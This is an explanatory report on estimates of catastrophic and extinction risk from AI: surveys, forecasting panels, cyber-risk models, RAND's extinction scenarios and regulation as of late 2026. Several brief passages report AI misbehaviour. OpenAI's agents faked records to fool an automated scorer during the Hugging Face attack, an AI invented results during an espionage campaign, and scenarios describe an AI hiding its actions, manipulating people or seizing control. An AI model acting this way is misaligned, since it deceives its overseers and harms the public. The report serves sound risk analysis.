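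Very small probabilities are also hard to measure. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds ("one in X") rather than a percentage. They may regard 1% as tiny but one in 100 as rather likely. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested that in the tournament.

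Although the two groups disagreed greatly about the size of the risk from AI, both gave the largest share to preventing an AI catastrophe when they imagined dividing an extra 10,000 dollars among efforts to prevent different catastrophes.

### What machine-learning researchers said in 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers is now mainly of historical interest, because its respondents answered in 2023, before AI agents could do much useful work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One group of 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances would ever cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5%, but a minority of high answers raised the average to 16.2%.

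Another group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance of the same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so this median should have been no higher than the other group's. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines working unaided could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date should be 69 years later.

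The 2047 date was also 14 years earlier than the 2061 date from a previous survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers had learned from recent progress or were following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University whose average answer to a slightly altered version of the 5% question was 50.5% before the event began. People who choose to attend an event about the end of humanity are clearly not a typical sample, and surveys that rely on volunteers may have a milder form of the same problem.

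### The newer panel and the effect of the question

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. Its members include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Because the panel stays the same, changes in its answers are less likely to come from changes in who took part.

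The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

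The same panel gave much lower estimates for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
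| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Asking about a different outcome reduced the experts' estimate for 2050 from 62% to between 1% and 5%. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' estimate for a catastrophe by 2050 was about seven times the superforecasters'. The estimates in two headlines about "AI catastrophe" can therefore differ more because of the question than because of who answered it.

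The LEAP answers also allow a rough check of the Delphi estimates. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that a smaller event of this kind, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying their 62% chance of such an event by a quarter gives about 15%. That is below the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though LEAP's question would count an accident that killed 50 people. The Delphi study's inclusion of intangible harms, its use of averages and its more worried participants could all help explain the difference. The LEAP answers would be very hard to reconcile with an 85% chance of catastrophe by 2030, which is another reason not to treat the Delphi risks as independent.

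The newer panel doesn't seem more worried than the tournament's AI experts, even though AI progressed quickly between 2022 and 2026. Even assuming rapid progress, its experts put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of people by 2100 at 10%, compared with 12% among the tournament's AI experts, who made no such assumption. But the two groups were made up of different people, and the newer panel covers a wider range of professions, so the comparison can't show whether anyone has become less worried.

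The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project in which 22people, chosen because they disagreed, worked together to find out why. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The concerned group put the chance that more than 60% of people would die within some five-year period before 2100 at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%. Their forecasts were much closer for a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, at 40% and 30%.

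The two groups therefore differed by a factor of more than 160 on the narrowest question and hardly at all on the broadest. Sceptics who give a tiny chance of extinction this century may still think AI could eventually go very badly, so they are less complacent than the 0.12% suggests. The disagreement still matters, because a government would act very differently if it expected a disaster this century rather than some time in the next thousand years.

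### How earlier forecasts have scored

Some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and forecasters usually underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, for instance, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

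Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. Individuals in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the existing trend. Participants' accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk, so the scores don't show whose estimates of extinction risk to believe.

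The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress still matters because their low estimates of extinction risk depended partly on powerful AI arriving late, so correcting it might raise those estimates. In follow-up answers that assumed AI would be able to replace human labour by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold, to 1%. That is still far below the estimates of the most worried experts.

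Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* partially tests whether people who expect AI to be dangerous exaggerate its progress. It scored the forecasts of 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform workers at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most tests of AI ability, and their largest error was an underestimate. They expected the best model to solve 62% of the problems in Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, but it solved 82%.

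The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, with a median forecast of 2% against a result of about 0.6%. They predicted test scores better than society's response. Forecasts of catastrophe depend on both, which is a reason to treat them with caution.

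Even recent forecasts can go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts, surveyed in April and May, expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

These misses are a good reason to give more weight to scenarios of rapid progress, but they are much weaker evidence about what would follow from it. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so even perfect forecasts of the next few years might not settle their disagreement about extinction.

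### Personal estimates as testimony

Hubinger's September 2026 estimate of a "more than 10%" chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is one person's judgement. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* joked that this was slightly below the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs. People who set odds on American football can learn from thousands of past games, but, as Jake Gold objects, nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

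Such a number is better judged by what the person giving it was in a position to know. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence came from direct knowledge. The chance of extinction also depends on what other companies, governments and future AI systems do, and an Anthropic researcher has much less inside information about them. Carlsmith's estimate at least comes with six premises that critics can dispute one by one.

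The public also hears a biased selection of these numbers, because a researcher who privately thinks the risk is 0.5% is unlikely to make the news. At the published extremes, Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero. Averaging the two would give about 50%, which neither of them believes and no evidence supports.

### Why experts disagree

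Some experts may reject arguments about AI risk because they have never come across them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual argument for expecting AI to seek power. The least worried experts tended to know least about such concepts. Even so, 78% of those surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

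People who are already worried have more reason to read about the concepts, so a link between familiarity and worry doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry. Thorstad and Gallow know the literature on instrumental convergence very well and still think it supports much weaker conclusions than its defenders draw. A better test would be to teach the arguments and objections to a random half of a group of experts, then compare the two halves.

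Participants in the adversarial collaboration studied each other's arguments closely and still failed to come together, so their disagreement can't be explained by not knowing the other side's arguments. Koçak and colleagues traced disagreements about extinction on one podcast mainly to forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, but found that values and definitions mattered much more in the podcast's debate over AI companions. Some speakers thought that feeling less lonely was a benefit in itself, while others denied that comfort from a machine counted as real connection, and no experiment could settle that disagreement. Evidence could in principle settle much more of the dispute about extinction, but some of it may arrive too late to be useful.

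Koçak and colleagues also found that 76% of the conclusions in their collection depended on at least one unstated premise. An optimist might silently assume that people will notice a dangerous system before it does serious damage, while a pessimist might assume they won't. Survey answers show even less of the reasoning, because two people who both write "5%" may have different events in mind.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

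Critics often complain that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination in hiring. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Even if the warnings did distract people, that wouldn't make extinction any less likely, but it would be a reason to issue them more carefully.

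*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people, that tested the complaint. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then reported how worried they were about different risks. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

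The experiments are strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that worrying about one danger leaves people less able to worry about another. But they measured responses to only a few headlines, so they couldn't show what years of such coverage might do. Money and time are also limited, even if worry isn't. A parliamentary committee that spends its only hearing of the month on extinction has none left that month for software used in hiring.

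*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented harms. To test this, researchers would have to track what institutions do, for example whether grants for work on discrimination fell as grants for work on extinction rose. Both could also grow together, because the staff of a government office set up to deal with one danger from AI can look into others.

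## Risk models and scenario studies

Unlike someone who answers "5%" in a survey, people who build risk models have to explain how the harm would happen, because they divide it into steps and estimate each one. The most detailed models cover familiar kinds of cyberattack and suggest that AI increases the losses from most of them, but they are of little use for disasters without precedent. For those, researchers write scenarios and assess whether each is possible. The RAND Corporation did this for human extinction and concluded that it would be very hard, but perhaps not impossible, for AI to kill everyone.

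### From capability to expected damage

A high score in a hacking test harms nobody. To get from test scores to losses, the AI safety organisation SaferAI multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate each number first for attackers without useful AI and then for attackers with it. The figures in this example are invented.

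| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 80 | 1.6 times |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | 1.25 times |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $96 million | 4.8 times |

No input rises by more than 60%, but the expected damage rises almost fivefold. By the same arithmetic, if defenders cut the chance of success from 8% to 4%, the expected damage falls to $48 million.

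The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each step, because the attacker has to get in, run a program, gain wider access, find the valuable data and so on. If an attack has nine steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds only 13% of the time. Raising each step to 90% raises the total to 39%. An AI that helps a little with every step can therefore increase the chance of success more than one that helps a lot with a single step.

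*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses almost the same formula but holds the damage per successful attack fixed in its main calculation. In the invented example, that would give $77 million instead of $96 million. Holding damage fixed is simpler, but it leaves out the possibility that AI helps attackers reach larger victims.

### SaferAI's nine models

SaferAI's nine scenarios range from an amateur who alters invoices to a leading state that steals secrets. For each one, the researchers first used police reports, security companies' data and past cases to estimate the damage without AI.

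The ransomware model for small and medium-sized businesses starts with ten gangs that each make 200 attacks a year. Each attack has a 6.4% chance of success, and a successful one costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, so the yearly damage is about $102 million. As a check, Murray and colleagues calculated what the criminals would earn. Each ten-member gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible. But income per gang doesn't depend on the number of gangs, so this doesn't check that number, and the sources for the other inputs give widely different figures. For example, one security company's figure for the average ransom was about four times another's.

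Murray and colleagues then estimated how AI would change each number. They used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which consists of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They asked experts how many gangs there would be, and how often the gangs would get in, if an AI could solve a given task. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited took part. These experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed them and then revised them.

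This took so much work that the human experts covered only the small-business ransomware model. For the other eight, the researchers told copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. A human expert then looked for implausible answers.

The last step was Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer picks a value for each number from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times to get a spread of possible results. The simulated experts' answers for small-business ransomware gave these yearly losses.

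| AI available to attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely value | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The high estimate for 2025 models is about 200 times the low one. The most likely value is almost the same as the $102 million baseline without AI, but that baseline was calculated by simply multiplying best guesses. Murray and colleagues measured uplift by comparing averages, and the very high results raise those averages.

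By that measure, the AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, but neither set of tasks measures the ability to deceive people, so that estimate rests on an assumption that models good at hacking are also good at fraud.

The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for the baseline, which removed some of the highest losses and lowered the average, so part of the fall probably comes from the method. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is mixed evidence on whether AI helps skilled attackers. The attackers left most of the tactical work to AI, but the AI invented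 some of its results.

The simulated experts may also have been too cautious in general. On the one model both groups assessed, their probability estimates were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Across the whole model, the human experts expected a much larger increase in damage, in some cases more than ten times as large.

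Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. In their risk models, attackers can get around an AI's safeguards and defenders don't respond with better protection, and both assumptions raise the estimates. The figures are also out of date. "Best models of October 2025" referred to a model that solved 55% of Cybench, and by the end of that year the best result was 82%.

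The models are more useful for locating disagreements. Two experts whose damage estimates differ tenfold can see whether they disagree about the number of gangs or about a gang's chance of breaking in. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) also point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that people can check a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage against real losses, which is much harder with a forecast that damage will rise "significantly".

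### Rare, extreme losses

An average does not show whether losses are rare and huge or frequent and smaller. Losing 100 billion dollars once in 100 years gives the same yearly average as losing a billion dollars every year, but only the first is a catastrophe by the usual threshold. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the damage per attack probably has a "fat tail", meaning that rare, huge losses make up much of the average, and that experts find such losses hard to estimate. They suggest that governments might prefer to know the chance that damage will exceed a given amount.

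Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tried to estimate such chances from insurance claims. They used an AI model to search claims from 2020 to 2024 for incidents that hit several organisations at once, and found more than 150. Because claims don't show the full economic loss, they measured each incident by its number of victims. They then linked the results to known disasters, such as CrowdStrike's faulty update.

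The incident sizes plausibly followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an incident rarer by the same factor, in this case five to seven. Because that factor is less than ten, each tenfold step up in size adds more to total losses than the one before. If there are six $1 billion incidents for every $10 billion one, for example, the six cost $6 billion together and the larger one costs $10 billion. The average loss therefore depends mainly on the largest possible incidents, which nobody has seen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that losses from AI agents could come to follow a similar pattern, even though the number of incidents appears to be falling relative to use.

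Henderson and colleagues extend the curve and expect an incident that costs 100 to 250 billion dollars about once in 206 years, which implies about a 2.4% chance of one within five years. The panel of Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21%. The two figures would match if AI made such incidents about ten times as frequent. But the panel also counted deaths and intangible harm, so its members did not necessarily expect such a large increase in cyber incidents alone.

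The 206-year figure is based on only five years of claims, which end before the first reported attack that AI mostly carried out. A longer record might not help. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the history of cyberattacks is misleading because most attackers want money. These attackers strike often but usually do limited damage, while the worst losses would come from the few who want to destroy something everyone depends on.

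The paper makes the point with a simple theorem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance each year of a destructive attack that costs 100 billion dollars, and that ordinary crime costs at most 5 billion in any other year. The average loss in the worst 1% of years is then exactly 100 billion, and it would stay the same even if police halved ordinary crime. A model fitted to ordinary crime would miss it completely. The theorem assumes that such destructive attackers exist and can succeed, so it can't help estimate the 1% chance. But at least one destructive attack, NotPetya, came from military hackers rather than criminals seeking a profit.

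The risk is even harder to estimate for attacks that nobody has tried. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs who attack the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The past number of such attackers is zero, so multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. Someone would have to choose a new starting number without data to guide the choice.

Nuclear engineers also have few disasters to learn from, but they know what a reactor is made of. In 1975 the American Reactor Safety Study listed the ways in which pumps, valves and operators could fail, estimated how likely each failure was and calculated how often a combination would damage a reactor. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that this method suits AI poorly because a general-purpose model can do so many things in so many settings that nobody can list in advance all the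 ways it could fail. After a workshop with 22 experts, they reported that the field had not agreed on a best method.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a compromise for unprecedented events, in which people first describe in detail how a disaster might unfold and analysts then estimate its frequency and cost as an insurer would. This should at least reveal possibilities missing from the historical record. But the frequency would still be a judgement, and a vivid story might lead people to overestimate it.

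### RAND's three routes to extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examines only what is possible, which avoids the problem of estimating frequency. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* how a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the deliberately bold hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One convincing scenario would refute it. The team examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try.

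They judged that nuclear war would not be enough. Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people live too far apart. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not contaminate all the farmland. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that the study gave another reason, that strict safeguards currently keep AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons at all. This reason is less durable than the first, because a government could weaken the safeguards by giving AI a part in launch decisions, which would not increase the number of warheads.

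Disease came closer to causing extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave fewer than 5,000, a pathogen would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million. The team thought a combination of pathogens might be almost that lethal. The AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, after the people who ran its power stations had died. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

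The third route was to heat the planet until nobody could live on it, using industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Ordinary climate change would not do this, because people could move towards the poles. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of the gases would be enough, which is less than the world's annual plastic production. They called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, but they couldn't say what an AI would contribute. An AI would have to arrange production on a vast scale and hide both the factories and the warming from everyone who monitors the atmosphere.

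The routes could also be combined. A disease would not need to be quite as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the remaining population centres.

For any of these routes, the team concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction;
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

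The 2026 test results relate mostly to the second. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but breaking into one undefended system is far less than running a secret chemical industry. The fourth looks much more distant, since data centres still depend on people for electricity, repairs and spare parts.

RAND used a very strict definition of extinction, so its doubts about extinction don't show that smaller disasters are unlikely. A nuclear war that killed nine-tenths of humanity would not have met that definition, but its death toll would have been thousands of times the million-death threshold.

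### Objections from both sides

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND was far too confident because it looked at three methods and gave no reason why a superhuman AI would keep to them. People who try to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves will probably miss some, just as a chess beginner can't list the ways a grandmaster might win.

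Its other objection is that an AI could take control first and kill later, or not at all. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that had gained control in this way could take its time over what it did next, and it could order some people to act against others.

This seems a good criticism of using RAND's study as a guide to existential risk, because permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. The Dutch example is weaker, because Germany already had an army in the country and its threat of more bombing was credible, since everyone knew Germany had more bombers. The Observatory doesn't explain how an AI would reach a comparable position. One commenter similarly objected that an AI would have only limited tools and that a critic of RAND ought to name at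 least one method the team had missed.

Sceptics, by contrast, object that possible scenarios are too easy to produce. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that scientific claims must be open to disproof. A strength of RAND's study is that its hypothesis meets this standard, unlike the claim that "a superintelligence would find a way".

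Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says a pathogen is hard to make in practice. The sequence, temperature and order of the steps all have to be right, and if any of them is wrong, the attempt fails. Xing says drugs would be easy to develop if a good design were enough. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that an AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, since many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. That person could still fail for the reasons Xing gives.

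A scenario that nobody can rule out may still be extremely unlikely. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of acquiring each of RAND's four requirements, given that it already has the previous ones. Its chance of acquiring all four is then about 6%. If the chance at each step is 5% instead, the overall chance is one in 160,000. The 50% and 5% are invented, but RAND's findings are compatible with either.

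The Observatory is right that the study can't show that people are safe, and the sceptics are right that it can't show that they are in much danger. Vermeer argues against halting AI development, saying that people would give up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain disaster. That conclusion depends on how likely the disaster is, which his team did not try to estimate.

### Finding where to break the chain

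A scenario can be useful even if nobody knows its probability, because it may reveal a step that people can block. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) calls this risk pathway modelling. Chin starts with a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological attack, these are a model with dangerous knowledge, the release of a pathogen, and mass illness and death. He then fills in the steps between them and looks for measures that would work at each.

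Suppose an attack needs four steps, three of which succeed 90% of the time and one only 20%. The whole attack succeeds about 15% of the time. Halving the success rate of any step would halve the total, so defenders can choose whichever step is easiest to obstruct. But AI can't help attackers much with the three easy steps, since even perfect help would only raise each from 90% to 100%. If it raised the hard step from 20% to 80%, though, attacks would succeed four times as often. Researchers who test models should therefore concentrate on the hard steps.

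Murray and colleagues describe a study in which Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 real incidents to look for bottlenecks in cyberattacks, defined as steps that took at least 10% of the attacker's total effort. Rodriguez's team then measured how much AI reduced the cost of getting past each bottleneck.

The same reasoning supports Vermeer's recommendations to reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and watch more closely for new diseases. Each would make one kind of disaster harder to cause, whether by an AI, a government or a terrorist group. They would be worthwhile even if the worries about AI proved mistaken.

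However, attackers can take another route when one step is blocked. SaferAI's models include only one main sequence of steps in each scenario, so they may overstate how much a single barrier would achieve. The method also works poorly for gradual disempowerment, which may offer no single step to block, and Murray and colleagues don't claim that it covers such diffuse risks.

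## How far AI is regulated, and whether rules reduce the risk

By December 2026, the European Union, China and California had binding rules covering the most capable AI models, and New York's were due to take effect in January 2027. Most of these rules require companies to assess and disclose dangers, but few let anyone stop a dangerous model. No study has directly measured whether the rules make a catastrophe less likely.

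| Rules | Who is bound | Main duties | Highest penalty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable | Test models, reduce major risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information, no known fine |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
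| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| US federal policy | No general law for these models | Voluntary accord, plus export controls | None under the accord | Export restriction in June 2026 |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of services to the public in China | Security assessment, registration, control of content | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws | Yes, mainly over content |
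| UK policy | Nobody specifically | Voluntary testing | None | Not applicable |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

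The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and changes to the Act in July 2026 did not postpone them. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. It can also inspect a model and restrict access to it, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The July changes delayed the requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software for hiring or for running critical infrastructure, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Companies now have until December 2027 to meet those requirements, or August 2028 if the AI is part of a product such as a medical device.

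In late August, the Commission's AI Office used its new powers for the first time. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside testing. It separately questioned more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Such requests are a first step and don't mean a company broke the law. The AI Office may struggle to check the answers, because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

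The Act's duties mainly concern models on the EU market, so it is less clear how far they apply to models that companies never release. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus too much on the terms of a model's release and too little on how companies contain and use it, which is where OpenAI failed in July.

### American states

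*California SB 53* (2025) covers developers' internal use of their own models. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

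SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. These thresholds are far below the usual ones for a catastrophe. The penalties are also low, with a maximum of a million dollars per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to face it. The EU's maximum fine for a company with revenue of 20 billion dollars would be 600 million.

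The law also lets companies decide what to promise in their plans. A company that breaks its plan can face a penalty, but it may change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This could reward vague plans, because a precise promise is easier to break. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

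SB 53 may not even have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents faked some records, but mainly to fool an automated scorer, so this definition probably does not fit.

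California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta says the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A win for California would support Jensen Huang's view that existing law already covers much of the danger. But the state sued four months after the attack, and suing after a catastrophe would not undo the harm.

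New York's amended RAISE Act, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows SB 53 but adds a state office that can write further rules and that large developers will pay for. Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports compulsory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. California went a little further in September 2026 by creating a framework for independent audits of AI and a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

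### Federal policy and the fight over state laws

Congress has not passed a general law on the most capable models, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the administration's later measures are not statutes either.

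Political pressure can still discourage states from regulating AI. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a bill much like SB 53 was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

Technology companies have a practical reason to want a single national rule, since those that operate nationwide could face conflicting state definitions and deadlines. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry group's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). However, a weak national law that overrode state laws would leave people less protected than they are now. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objects to a proposed three-year freeze on state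 laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from adding requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. Its Democratic co-author is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws, but her Republican co-author has not agreed, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, 80,000 Hours therefore expects more from narrower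 measures with support in both parties, such as better protection against model theft.

### China and Britain

China's main rules on generative AI date from August 2023. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Regulators have acted against thousands of AI products, so these rules have been enforced far more than SB 53. But they mostly cover the content AI produces for the public, and they exempt AI that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. An incident like the Hugging Face one at a Chinese company could fall outside these rules, though China's general cybersecurity laws would still apply.

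Britain has no law specifically for the most capable models. AISI can't demand access to them or block their release, so a developer can refuse a test or ignore an alarming result. AISI's voluntary tests have still produced some of the best public evidence on AI hacking, including the "Zero Energy" results.
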